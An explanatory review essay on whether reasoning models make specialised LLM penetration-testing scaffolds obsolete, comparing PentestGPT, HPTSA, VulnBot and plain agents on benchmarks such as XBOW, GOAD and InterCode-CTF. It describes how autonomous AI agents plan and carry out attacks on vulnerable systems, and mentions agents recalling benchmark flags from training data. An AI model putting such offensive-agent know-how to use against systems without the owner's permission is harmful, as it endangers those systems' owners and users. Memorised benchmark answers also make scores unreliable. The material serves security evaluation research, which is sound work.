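# Whether reasoning models make specialized hacking-agent scaffolds obsolete

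## Scaffolds, plain agents and reasoning models

Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile intruder does. They use a real attacker's tools and techniques, then tell the owner what needs repair. *CHECK penetration testing*, a guidance page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the process to a medical check-up. Tests are expensive because they require scarce experts. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated testing that includes a large experiment, puts the price of one comprehensive test at $2,500 to $50,000 and reports that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week.

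Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate hacking with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They built elaborate programs around the models, called scaffolds (some authors say "harnesses"), with separate modules for planning, memory and tool selection. A scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and in what order it works. Models have since improved a great deal, and recent ones score highly on practice targets with little more than a command line. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) ask whether security scaffolds are "a transient artifact of insufficient models, or a permanent feature of the problem domain".

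### What a test demands and what a model lacks

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, divide a penetration test into four phases. The tester gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), lists its services and possible entry points (enumeration), gets in through a weakness (exploitation), and then gains more privileges on that machine and moves to others on the network (post-exploitation). The tester looks broadly at first, then digs into whatever seems promising, and has to keep judging which leads are worth more time. Early findings can become useful later, as when a password found on the first day opens a machine discovered on the third.

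A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can suggest a command but can't run it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the earliest systems a human typed in every command and pasted the output back; PentestGPT, the first well-known scaffold, worked this way. Later programs automated these steps with a tool loop, often called ReAct. The program sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with a command. The program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model for the next command. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out.

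That growing text is a problem because a model can take in only so much at once (its context window), and it becomes less reliable well before the window is full. In a test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% with the window 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. Penetration-testing tools produce a lot of output, so a long engagement fills the window quickly. Much of a scaffold exists to keep the text short without losing details found early on, such as a password.

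A plain agent is one model in a simple tool loop, with no security-specific planner, roles, memory or search. The usual example today is a coding agent, a general programming assistant that reads files and runs commands, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Baselines Before Architecture* that coding agents are the right control for web targets, because attacking a web application is largely a programming job of sending a request, parsing the response, changing something and trying again, while keeping the intermediate results in variables. A coding agent is plain only in the sense that it lacks parts made for security work. Its developers have still carefully engineered its standing instructions and the way it handles files and long histories.

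### One errand, three designs

A harmless task shows how the designs differ. An agent has permission to open all five computers in a small office. It must find the current price list and report the price of a desk lamp. The second computer holds an old list and a note that the current one has moved to the archive folder on the fourth.

The plain agent lists the files on the first computer, finds nothing and moves to the second, where it opens the old list and reads the note. Its context now holds both, along with every file listing so far. It then goes to the fourth computer, opens the archive folder, reads the price and reports it. No information is lost between steps, because one agent takes them all in sequence. With five hundred computers instead of five, thousands of lines of file names might follow the note before the agent needs it.

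In a planner–executor scaffold, one model call keeps the plan and another carries out the tasks. Cochise, the small reference program by Happe and Cito, follows this pattern and would handle the errand roughly as follows. The planner writes a task list with a branch for each computer and picks the first task, "search computer two for price lists". The program starts a fresh executor, gives it only that task and runs it in its own tool loop. When the executor judges the task complete or reaches a limit on the number of rounds, it returns a summary, and the program discards the executor and its running text. The planner reads the summary, revises the list and sends a new executor to the archive folder on computer four. Each executor's text stays short, and one executor's confusion can't spread to the next. But the planner receives only the summary, so if the executor reports "old price list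 found" and leaves out the note, the note never reaches the planner.

In a hierarchical multi-agent scaffold, a managing agent delegates work to several specialists, each with instructions and tools for its own kind of task. For the errand, these might be a file finder, a document reader and a checker that confirms the list is the current one. The manager sends the finder to search the computers, passes the old list and the note to the reader, learns about the archive folder from the reader, and sends the finder out again. In penetration testing, the specialists cover areas such as reconnaissance or web attacks, and the manager picks the one needed at each step.

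Splitting a small task among several agents is excessive; multi-agent designs are useful mainly on long jobs, if at all. According to Peng and colleagues, dividing the work eases the load on the context window and allows specialization, but every handover can lose information, and a managing agent that misreads the situation can misdirect all the others. They also see single-agent designs gaining ground again as models improve. The distinction between the designs is not always clear. Deng and colleagues call their own system, PentestGPT V2, a single agent, while Peng and colleagues list an executor and a summarizer inside it.

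### What reasoning training changed

Unless prompted to think step by step, earlier chat models answered almost immediately, and the first words of the reply committed them to an approach. Scaffolds added deliberation through separate model calls, with one to draft a plan, another to act and perhaps a third to criticize the result.

Developers then began to train models to reason without being prompted to. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the chains of thought that led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers or acts, in which it lists options, tries one, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. If such a model runs the office errand in the plain loop, it may open the old list and write that the date is last year's, that the note mentions an archive, and that it should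 therefore try computer four next. The program used to get this planning from a separate call to a planner, but the model now does it as part of its own reasoning.

Reasoning models have not obviously replaced the other parts of a scaffold. The chain of thought shares the context window with everything else, so it does not by itself recover a fact that has dropped out of that window. It also can't supply a missing tool. A model that checks its own work may repeat its own mistake, which is one reason to keep a separate checker. Even Deng and colleagues, who think much of the older scaffolding was there to compensate for weak models, hold that the program still needs to keep records outside the context window.

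Three terms are easy to confuse. "Reasoning model" describes how developers trained a model. "Thinking mode" is a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off within the same model. "Reasoning effort" is a setting, typically with levels such as low, medium and high, that controls how much the model deliberates before it acts.

Replacing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from before the reasoning generation, with GPT-5 changes many things besides reasoning. Turning thinking on or off within one model changes much less, and Deng and colleagues chose GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for their main experiment because these models allow it. With thinking off, a model still has the habits it learned in training and can still write a line or two of planning between commands. The comparison therefore measures the value of extended deliberation during use and probably understates the overall effect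 of reasoning training. The setting readers most often have to search for is effort. Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium effort when they compared coding agents and prompts; a score for the same model at high effort would be a different measurement.

He and colleagues also describe models trained by reinforcement learning specifically for penetration testing, with a reward each time they break into a practice target. The dispute about scaffolds mostly concerns general reasoning models that anyone can rent, rather than specialized models like these.

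### Targets and scores

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The organizer hides a secret string, the flag, where an agent can reach it only by breaking in. The agent solves the task by returning the flag and gets no credit for partial progress.

The most common set is the XBOW benchmark, which consists of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each with one flag. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, gave outside testing firms a list of vulnerability classes, left the design to them, and published the whole set in November 2024 (Waisman, 2024, *XBOW validation benchmarks*). The applications contain a "canary string", a distinctive text that lets developers recognize the material and keep it out of training data, though doing so is voluntary. The tasks are also short, typically one to three steps by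 Deng and colleagues' count.

GOAD, the Game of Active Directory, is a longer exercise. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts and computers, which it groups into domains. OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory*, a web-security community's catalog of practice targets, lists GOAD as a lab of five virtual machines in three domains, built by Orange Cyberdefense. Two of the domains are parent and child, and the third is separate, according to the release notes in *Game Of Active Directory v2*. An attacker has to use what they get from one machine to attack the next, and a successful attack takes five to ten linked steps. Some scores count compromised machines out of five, and others count captured domains out of three.

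Both targets can make an agent look more capable than it is, because they were built to be breakable. A real system may have no exploitable weakness, and a tester has to know when to stop.

The result of a single run depends heavily on chance, so success is measured in two ways. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved in at least one of k attempts. If every task had the same probability p of success and the attempts were independent, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k; with p at one half, a second attempt would raise the score from 50% to 75%. In practice, the probability varies between tasks. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other half also has a pass@1 of 50%, but it gains nothing from a second attempt. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k therefore shows how much chance allows repeated attempts to raise a score.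 Because repetition costs money, comparing two plain attempts with one scaffolded attempt is fair only if the scaffolded attempt costs about twice as much as a plain one.

### Three claims inside "obsolete"

People who call security scaffolds obsolete may mean different things. The strongest claim is that a scaffold adds nothing to a current reasoning model. A weaker claim is that it adds less than it did to older models. A third is that only some of its parts still help, so that, for example, the memory is still useful but the planner no longer is.

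Testing the claim that scaffolds add nothing requires running a current model with and without one. Showing that they add less than before requires the same comparison on an older model as well. To find out which parts still work, researchers have to remove them one at a time. If a scaffold raises the score of today's best model by five points, scaffolds do add something, but they may still add less than they used to.

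A scaffold that has no effect on an agent's score might still be worth having. Happe and Cito list other reasons to keep one. It can hold the agent's commands for approval, keep the logs on a machine that the agent cannot alter, and help small models that an organization runs on its own hardware.

### Measuring the gain

Scaffold gain is the score with a specialized scaffold minus the score of a plain agent on the same model, tasks and budget. Dhakal and colleagues use a similar measure, the "architecture residual", which is a scaffold's published score minus that of the nearest comparable plain agent. They treat a residual of up to 5 points as practically no difference and one above 15 as substantial.

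Whether a scaffold appears to help newer models less can depend on whether its gain is measured in percentage points or some other way. In a hypothetical example, a scaffold raises an old model's score from 20% to 35% and a new model's from 60% to 68%.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 15 | 8 |
| Relative to the plain score | 75% | 13% |
| Share of failures removed | 15 of 80, or 19% | 8 of 40, or 20% |

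The scaffold's gain over the plain agent has roughly halved in percentage points and fallen even more sharply in relative terms. But the scaffold still solves about one in five of the tasks that the plain agent fails, as before.

A similar pattern appears in real data from Deng and colleagues, who ran five older systems on the XBOW benchmark. With GPT-4o, the worst system solved 27% and the best 39%. With GPT-5, the range was 40% to 49%. They report that the gap narrowed from 44% to 22.5%, measured relative to the worst system's score. In percentage points, it fell from 12 to 9. As a share of the worst system's failures, it barely changed, from about 16% (12 of 73) to 15% (9 of 60). The comparison is among scaffolds and includes no plain agent, but the arithmetic is the same.

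Percentage points suit a buyer because they show how many more tasks the scaffold solves. The share of the plain agent's failures that the scaffold fixes is a fairer measure of the trend across models, because the largest possible relative gain shrinks as the plain agent's score rises. If the plain agent already solves 60% of tasks, even a perfect scaffold could raise its score by only two thirds. But the tasks that a strong model still fails are presumably the hardest, and some may be broken, so fixing the same share of them doesn't necessarily mean the scaffold helped as much.

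Every measure of a scaffold's benefit becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. With GPT-5.5, the plain agent of Dhakal and colleagues averaged 92.3% on the XBOW benchmark, so a scaffold could add at most 7.7 points. A small gain there may reflect the test more than the scaffold. When eight tasks remain unsolved, one lucky success changes the share of failures removed by an eighth.

Other confounds distort comparisons lower down the scale. Apart from differences in reasoning, newer models have longer context windows, write better code, follow instructions more closely and know more about security tools. Any of these could shrink the gain from a scaffold. Newer models also tend to get larger budgets. Dhakal and colleagues allowed $0.75 per task for GPT-5 and $5 for GPT-5.5, though they later found that GPT-5.5 would still have solved 89 of the 104 tasks within the lower limit.

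The XBOW tasks have been public for almost two years, so a newer model is more likely to have been trained on them. Dhakal and colleagues planted fresh flags, which stops a model from reciting the answer but not from recalling how an application works. He and colleagues cite a comparison of fixed tasks with live competitions that found 71 cases of agents retrieving a flag from training data. Excluding those cases lowered the mean success rate by 29%. Such contamination raises the plain agent's score and leaves less room for a scaffold to show a gain.

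## PentestGPT and HPTSA, two frameworks built for models that did not reason

PentestGPT appeared in 2023 and HPTSA in 2024. Both got their best results with GPT-4, which predates reasoning models. GPT-4 is now outdated for penetration testing, but those results are still the baseline for any claim that scaffolds add less than they used to. The original papers establish that baseline less clearly than their headline figures suggest.

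### How bare models failed in 2023

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, first studied how models failed. They chose 13 practice machines (seven easy, four medium and two hard) from HackTheBox and VulnHub, which supply deliberately vulnerable computers for training. To measure partial progress as well as complete break-ins, they split the standard solutions into 182 sub-tasks, such as finding a machine's open services or cracking a password.

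They then tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on every machine through the public chat services. A certified penetration tester carried out each suggestion and reported the result. The tester had to follow the model exactly, even when it made obvious mistakes, and add no advice. The two exceptions were adjusting commands that the model had written for another version of a tool, and operating graphical programs for the model and describing the screen in words.

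GPT-4 broke into five machines and completed 95 sub-tasks. Bard broke into two machines and completed 50 sub-tasks, and GPT-3.5 broke into one and completed 42. The models failed most often because they lost context and stopped using what they had found earlier. The next most common cause was faulty commands. Often the model chose the right tool but got the settings wrong, and sometimes it invented a tool. The models also focused on their latest findings and neglected openings they had found before.

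### PentestGPT

PentestGPT divides the work as a human team would, with a lead who plans and juniors who carry out single tasks. Each of its three modules has its own conversation with the model.

The reasoning module directs the penetration test. It keeps a task tree, written as an indented list in plain text. One entry might record a finished scan and the three services it found. Below it, each service has its own branch, with sub-tasks marked as done, failed or still to do. The model rewrites the list after every result. Because the result of one command should not alter the whole plan, a check then confirms that only the lowest entries have changed, and the model has to redo the update if anything else has. Finally, the module lists the open sub-tasks, judges which is most likely to lead to a break-in and passes it on.

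The generation module starts a new conversation for each sub-task so that the test history does not distract the model. It expands the sub-task into detailed steps, then turns each step into a command or a description of what to click. The parsing module condenses long material such as tool output, web pages and source code before it reaches the other modules.

PentestGPT was a planner–executor scaffold in which a person ran the commands. That person also told the parsing module what kind of text it would receive, and could question the reasoning module or correct the tree.

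The tree helped PentestGPT on a practice machine where a successful attack had to combine two services. GPT-4 alone found the weakness in one service but never connected it with the other. PentestGPT examined both, returned to the first, found that both services exposed the same files, and completed the attack.

Deng and colleagues decided against relying on a model with a longer context window because one tool can produce thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and because a model may favor recent material even when everything fits. They also considered storing results in a searchable database, but the results were so similar that searches often returned the wrong ones.

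With GPT-4, PentestGPT broke into eight of the 13 machines, compared with five for GPT-4 alone. With GPT-3.5, it broke into two, compared with one for GPT-3.5 alone. The paper's best-known figures are for sub-tasks, where PentestGPT completed 228.6% more than GPT-3.5 used directly and 58.6% more than GPT-4.

The 228.6% figure appears to compare PentestGPT on GPT-4 with bare GPT-3.5, so it combines the gains from a better model and from the scaffold. Both percentages work out if PentestGPT on GPT-4 completed 138 sub-tasks, which is 228.6% more than the 42 that bare GPT-3.5 completed and 58.6% more than 87, the implied count for bare GPT-4. But the paper's results table lists 95 sub-tasks for bare GPT-4, which would reduce the scaffold's gain to 45%. By that count, 53 of the 96 extra sub-tasks over bare GPT-3.5 would come from the better model and 43 from the scaffold.

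The researchers switched off PentestGPT's modules one at a time to see which mattered, using GPT-4 throughout. Without the parsing module, the score fell only slightly, because most output fit in the 32,000-token window. Without the generation module, PentestGPT did little better than GPT-4 alone. Without the reasoning module and its tree, it completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full system and did worse than GPT-4 alone.

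Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT on ten machines that were then live on HackTheBox, with five attempts at each. It captured five of the machines at least once. Overall, 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded, and the model fees totaled $131.50. In a student hacking competition, its score would have placed it 24th among 248 teams. Deng and colleagues did not run the model without the scaffold in either test, so these results show that PentestGPT was useful but not how much the scaffold contributed.

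### HPTSA

HPTSA ("hierarchical planning and task-specific agents") ran without a human executor. Earlier work from the same research group had found that a single GPT-4 agent could exploit real vulnerabilities when given a description of them, but mostly failed without one. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) wrote that this was because the text of a session grows quickly and an agent that has started on one type of attack has trouble switching to another.

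HPTSA arranges its agents in three levels. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and types of weakness to investigate. A team manager follows those instructions to pick a specialist. The manager also sees what earlier specialists found, so it can send one back with better directions or try a different one. Of the six specialists, four each handle one class of web vulnerability, one uses the automatic scanner ZAP, and one is a generalist. All have a browser, a command line and file tools. Each has its own instructions and five or six documents the researchers collected about its specialty.

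On one website, the manager ran the same specialist three times. It stopped early on the first run, found a flaw outside the test set on the second, and exploited the intended one on the third. Another specialist then failed three times. The manager gave the next specialist narrower instructions, directing it to an administration page that had come up in the earlier runs, and it exploited a second intended flaw on its first try. The manager was responsible for changing direction, so no specialist had to abandon its own line of attack.

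The test set contained 14 vulnerabilities in open-source web software, all of at least medium severity. "Zero-day" normally means a flaw that the people running the software don't know about. These 14 were public, dated February to May 2024, but they were newer than GPT-4's stated training data, and the agents received no description of them. The researchers reproduced the vulnerabilities in an isolated environment and checked each claimed success by hand.

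HPTSA with GPT-4 succeeded in 18% of single attempts (pass@1) and exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts (pass@5). These rates were 4.3 and 2.0 times those of the baseline, the group's earlier single agent without the vulnerability descriptions. Zhu and colleagues call pass@5 their primary measure because an attacker needs only one success, but the abstract reports the 4.3-fold improvement on pass@1.

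These ratios come from small counts. There were 70 attempts, five at each of 14 vulnerabilities. The published figures are consistent with 13 successes for HPTSA, spread over six vulnerabilities, and three for the single agent, each on a different vulnerability.

With a description of the flaw, the same single agent did far better, reaching a pass@5 of roughly 75%, or 1.8 times HPTSA's. On these tasks, the description helped much more than using a team of agents.

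The researchers also took HPTSA apart:

| Change to HPTSA | Effect on pass@1 | Effect on pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| One generic agent replaces the specialists | 2.1 times lower | 50% lower |
| Specialists lose their documents | 2.1 times lower | 20% lower |
| Specialists run in random order, without the hierarchy | 13 times lower | 6 times lower |

With only a generic agent to direct, HPTSA's planner and manager scored half the full system's pass@5, the paper's primary measure. That was no better than the single agent, though they did somewhat better than it on pass@1. The random version's result is consistent with one success in 70 attempts.

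HPTSA also depended on its model. When Zhu and colleagues ran it with two open models, Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, neither exploited any vulnerabilities. Both tended to repeat the same failed approach, and they refused more often than GPT-4 did.

### Retrieved documentation and fixed phases

*PentestAgent* (2024) describes a system of several agents that look up documentation while they work. They use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds passages related to the current task and adds them to the model's context. Its developers thought earlier frameworks had limited penetration-testing knowledge and wanted to make up for it.

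*VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides a penetration test into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, with a separate role and set of tools for each phase. Within a phase, a planner draws up a task graph, which lists each task and the tasks that must finish before it. The program checks each result and returns failed tasks to the planner. When a phase ends, a summarizer passes the main findings to the next role. This design keeps each role's text short, but an agent that discovers something new late in the test cannot return to reconnaissance.

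Kong and colleagues tested VulnBot on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 tasks, of which 11 use published vulnerabilities in real software. Llama 3.1-405B solved three tasks on its own and ten inside VulnBot. The smaller Llama 3.3-70B went from two to six. They also report that VulnBot beat GPT-4o, which solved seven, but they took the GPT-4o figure from another paper. That comparison involves different models and different step limits, with 30 or 60 steps per task for GPT-4o and 15 for VulnBot.

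### What each component was for

The developers explained most of these parts as answers to specific weaknesses in the models of the time.

| Component | Framework | Weakness | The developers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing module | PentestGPT | Short context | Tool output is long and mostly irrelevant |
| Task tree | PentestGPT | Short context, lost goals | The model forgets early findings and follows the latest lead |
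| Fresh conversation per sub-task, with steps before commands | PentestGPT | Poor tool knowledge | The model gets settings wrong and invents tools |
| Planner and team manager | HPTSA | Lost goals | A single agent struggles to drop one attack and try another |
| Specialist agents | HPTSA | Short context | One agent cannot explore, plan and attack within its window |
| Retrieved documentation | PentestAgent | Poor tool knowledge | Earlier frameworks know too little about penetration testing |
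| Fixed phases with separate roles | VulnBot | Short context | Early findings fade as later phases add text |
| Summarizer | VulnBot | Short context | Findings must survive the handover between phases |
| Task graph with checks | VulnBot | Lost goals, poor tool knowledge | The model issues faulty commands and does not recover |
| Separate roles in general | Multi-agent frameworks | Weak instruction-following | Added in hindsight by Deng and colleagues in 2026 |

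The HPTSA and VulnBot papers justified separate roles by context length and planning. Weak instruction-following, in the last row, is a later explanation from the 2026 paper on PentestGPT V2, in which Deng and colleagues look back at this generation of frameworks, including their own. They think newer models largely no longer need separate roles, summaries or retrieved documentation.

The 2023 results suggested that a larger context window reduces the need to summarize tool output, since PentestGPT performed almost as well without its parsing module once the window held 32,000 tokens. But a window four times as large did not stop models from losing context, at least in the two bare Llama models that Kong and colleagues tested. Those models had windows of 128,000 tokens, and the study still attributed 86 of their 203 failures to lost context.

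### How much of the gain came from the scaffold

The headline figures are hard to compare because each paper counts something different. They are much closer together when we count whole targets and compare PentestGPT, HPTSA and VulnBot each with the same model used without the framework.

| Framework and model | Targets | Plain model | With framework | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
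|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, GPT-4 | 13 machines | 5 | 8 | 23 | 3 of 8, or 38% |
| HPTSA, GPT-4 (pass@5) | 14 vulnerabilities | 3 | 6 | 21 | 3 of 11, or 27% |
| VulnBot, Llama 3.1-405B | 33 tasks | 3 | 10 | 21 | 7 of 30, or 23% |

A gain of about 20 points is a reasonable but rough first estimate for models of that generation. In two of the three rows, the gain comes from only three targets. If the framework and the plain model differed only on those three, chance alone would favor the framework on all of them one time in eight. The sub-tasks and repeated attempts make luck a less likely explanation, though attempts at the same target are not independent evidence.

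PentestGPT's baseline was better than its headline result suggests. Bare GPT-4 had the same kind of human executor and access to the same tools, and neither side could use automatic vulnerability scanners. The study of bare models covers 195 trials, which would be five per model and machine, but Deng and colleagues don't report how many attempts PentestGPT had on those machines. The bare models also ran in a chat service while PentestGPT used OpenAI's API, so their context windows may have differed. Most of the gain over GPT-4 probably still came from the scaffold, if "scaffold" includes the person operating it.

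The person running the commands may have contributed to PentestGPT's original gain. Kong and colleagues built a version in which a program extracted and ran the commands, and tested it on the Llama models. It solved two of the 33 tasks with one model and three with the other, the same as the bare models, and completed fewer sub-tasks than they did. This shows that the gain did not carry over automatically to another model, but it doesn't prove that the human was responsible for it, because the prompts were written for OpenAI's models and Kong and colleagues had a competing system to promote.

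HPTSA's baseline is harder to judge. It was an agent in a tool loop with the same nominal number of attempts, but Zhu and colleagues do not list its tools or say whether it had documents to read. Removing the documents from HPTSA cut its pass@1 by more than half, so giving a plain agent the same documents might have closed part of the gap. One HPTSA attempt could also include nine runs by specialists, as on the website described above, which amounts to retries that a single agent would not get. The available costs suggest that the difference in effort was not huge, since an HPTSA run averaged $4.39 and a run of the single agent with a description averaged $3.52. However, there is no cost figure for the agent without a description, which is the relevant baseline. Part of the twofold gain on pass@5 therefore probably comes from documents and retries rather than from the hierarchy.

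VulnBot has the most direct comparison, because the researchers ran the same Llama models with and without the framework. The bare model worked step by step from the output of its previous action, much like a plain agent. The paper gives a 15-step limit for VulnBot but no separate limit for the bare models.

Tests that remove a component do not fill these gaps. PentestGPT without its reasoning module did worse than bare GPT-4, and HPTSA without its hierarchy did worse than the single agent. On AutoPenBench's real-world tasks, VulnBot completed 55 sub-tasks, but only 27 without its summarizer, fewer than the bare model's 29. Such tests show that the remaining parts depended on the missing one. They overstate what that part added to a plain model, because they compare the full scaffold with an incomplete one that did worse than no scaffold.

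A later experiment, *AutoPentest* (2025), found almost no gain from a scaffold built on GPT-4o, which predates reasoning models. The scaffold and ChatGPT running the same model did about equally well at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with the scaffold slightly ahead on one machine. The paper leaves repeated runs on the same target to future work, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

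## A plain agent solves InterCode-CTF in 2024

Almost any scaffold can look good when researchers compare it with a badly equipped plain agent. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, set out to improve the plain agent itself. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* describes their agent, which solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) on InterCode-CTF, a set of beginners' hacking exercises. Earlier studies had reported 40%, 29% and 72%.

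### InterCode-CTF and its earlier scores

In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues assembled InterCode-CTF in 2023 from 100 exercises on picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. The agent receives a short description and any files it needs, works on a Linux command line, and has to return the flag. A third of the exercises test general computer skills. Most of the rest involve taking programs apart, breaking ciphers or recovering hidden data from files, and only six involve attacking a program or a website. Two of the researchers built the set in six hours and needed 3.5 minutes per exercise on average.

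With a limit of ten turns per task, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks, all within the first four turns. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small changes. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, and EnIGMA, a scaffold that gives the model interactive tools, solved 72 of 100.

These percentages refer to different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 tasks: 12 needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required the model to see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched the website it came from. DeepMind's exclusions are unclear. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, the documentation for a public version of the test, notes that DeepMind's main text mentions 19 excluded tasks and its appendix 26.

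The choice of tasks matters most for the comparison with EnIGMA. If EnIGMA failed all 15 of the tasks that Palisade left out, it solved 72 of the other 85, or 85%. If it solved all 15, its score on the other 85 was 67%. The plain agent's lead on those 85 tasks was therefore between 11 and 28 points. The published scores differ by 23 points, but the exact lead can't be determined from them.

### From a bare loop to a loop with a plan

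Turtayev and colleagues began with a bare loop much like the original one. The agent could issue ten commands per task. It saw only its last five commands and their output, and the program cut each output to 500 characters.

The researchers then read the logs and fixed the problems they found. They gave the agent its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output. They installed the programs and code libraries the agent had tried to use, and raised the limit to 12 turns because it often found a flag too late to submit it. They also turned on structured output, an OpenAI feature that makes the model reply in a fixed format, so that the agent's code could reliably extract the command.

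With these changes in place, they tried four designs:

- Plan&Solve lists the available files, asks the model for a plan and then carries it out, with a second round of planning before turn 6.
- Tree of Thoughts asks for five possible commands at each step. The program tries each one from the same starting state, and an evaluator keeps the two most promising.
- ReAct asks the model to write a short thought before every command.
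- ReAct&Plan adds one planning step to ReAct, before turn 12, and allows 30 turns.

| Design | Model issuing commands | Solved in one attempt (of 85) | Solved in several attempts (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | GPT-4o | 26 | 43 (ten attempts) |
| Bare loop | GPT-4 | 40 | 53 (ten attempts) |
| Bare loop | o1-preview | 49 | not run |
| Plan&Solve | not stated | 56 | not run |
| Tree of Thoughts | not stated | 62 | not run |
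| ReAct | GPT-4o | 71 | 76 (five attempts) |
| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o | 76 | 81 (five attempts) |

The paper's chart makes the size of the improvement hard to see. It shows the bare loop solving 49 tasks in one attempt and 53 in ten, but Turtayev and colleagues got the first figure with o1-preview and the second with GPT-4. The ReAct agent used GPT-4o, which had solved only 26 tasks in the bare loop. With one attempt and ten turns in both cases, ReAct and better equipment raised GPT-4o's score from 26 tasks to 71, a gain of 53 percentage points. The early frameworks gained only about 20 points, though on harder targets.

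### Which model did the reasoning

In the 95% result, GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, wrote every thought and chose every command, while o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, wrote the plan. The agent solved 81 tasks with this setup, 79 when GPT-4o also wrote the plan, and 78 with no plan. The reasoning model therefore accounts for two or three tasks at most, and the agent would have solved more than 90% of the tasks without it.

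In the bare loop, o1-preview solved 49 tasks and GPT-4o solved 26. Some difference between the models other than reasoning training must also matter in that loop, because the older GPT-4 beat GPT-4o there by 14 tasks. One possibility is the format of their commands, since the full agent solved eight fewer tasks when it went back to the original way of extracting them. GPT-4o in a well-equipped loop still solved 22 more tasks than o1-preview in the bare one.

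ReAct prompts the model to reason, which may account for some of the gain from 26 to 71. The experiment shows that a model could solve these tasks without reasoning training, though it may still have needed to reason when prompted.

### Tools, turns, attempts and planning

To find out which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the full agent and kept the five attempts:

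| Change to ReAct&Plan | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No additional packages | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

With five attempts instead of one, ReAct and ReAct&Plan each solved five more tasks. The bare loop gained more from ten attempts, solving 13 more tasks with GPT-4 and 17 more with GPT-4o. But even then, the bare loop with GPT-4o solved far fewer tasks than ReAct did in a single attempt, so retries alone can't explain the result.

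The agent solved four fewer tasks when it was limited to ten turns, but part of that drop may have come from losing the plan. The planning step came shortly before turn 12, so an agent that stopped at turn 10 would not have reached it unless the researchers moved it. The agent with 30 turns and no plan solved 78 tasks, only one more than the agent with ten turns. If the ten-turn agent had no plan, the extra turns alone added about one task and the plan added about three.

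Without the additional packages, the agent solved three fewer tasks. This probably understates the packages' value, because an agent with 30 turns and five attempts has time to find another way, while the original agent had much less room to do so. Ji, Wu and colleagues read the logs of the 2023 experiment for *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) and found that many failures came from missing code libraries, which the agent tried and failed to install.

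These differences are small enough for chance to matter. ReAct with five attempts solved 76 tasks in the main results, while the nearly identical "no plan" version solved 78. The score was also close to the maximum, and with five attempts, a retry can make up for a missing part of the agent.

The tests also don't explain most of the jump from 26 to 71. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but they always ran the better-equipped loop with one of the four designs. If Plan&Solve also used GPT-4o, the new equipment and a plan were enough to reach 56, or 30 of the 45 additional tasks. Writing a thought before every command would then account for roughly the other 15.

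In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an existing hacking agent with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model without reasoning training, and varied the number of attempts and turns separately. The agent solved an average of 58% of 36 InterCode tasks in one attempt of up to 20 turns. More attempts and more turns both raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. The agent often wasted extra turns because it got stuck repeating one command. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. Wei and colleagues could raise the success rate by more than 40% of its starting value for less than $36 of computing, without a larger model or outside help.

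### Weak baselines inflated early gains

Scaffolds looked more valuable than they were partly because they were compared with weak agents. One example is CTFAgent, a scaffold that Ji and colleagues built. It searches a database of security knowledge for hints and gives the model better tools, including a commercial program that turns compiled software back into readable code. It also allows 30 rounds per task. With GPT-4-Turbo and one attempt, CTFAgent solved 73 of the 100 InterCode tasks, while the original InterCode loop solved 39. The original loop solved no more tasks after the fourth round, as had happened with GPT-4 in 2023.

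The 34-point gain came from the knowledge database, better tools and more rounds. When Ji and colleagues removed only the database, the agent still solved 59 tasks. This version was fairly close to a well-equipped plain agent, although it also received handwritten tips on using its tools. The database therefore added 14 points, and the other 20 came from improvements that a plain agent could also have had.

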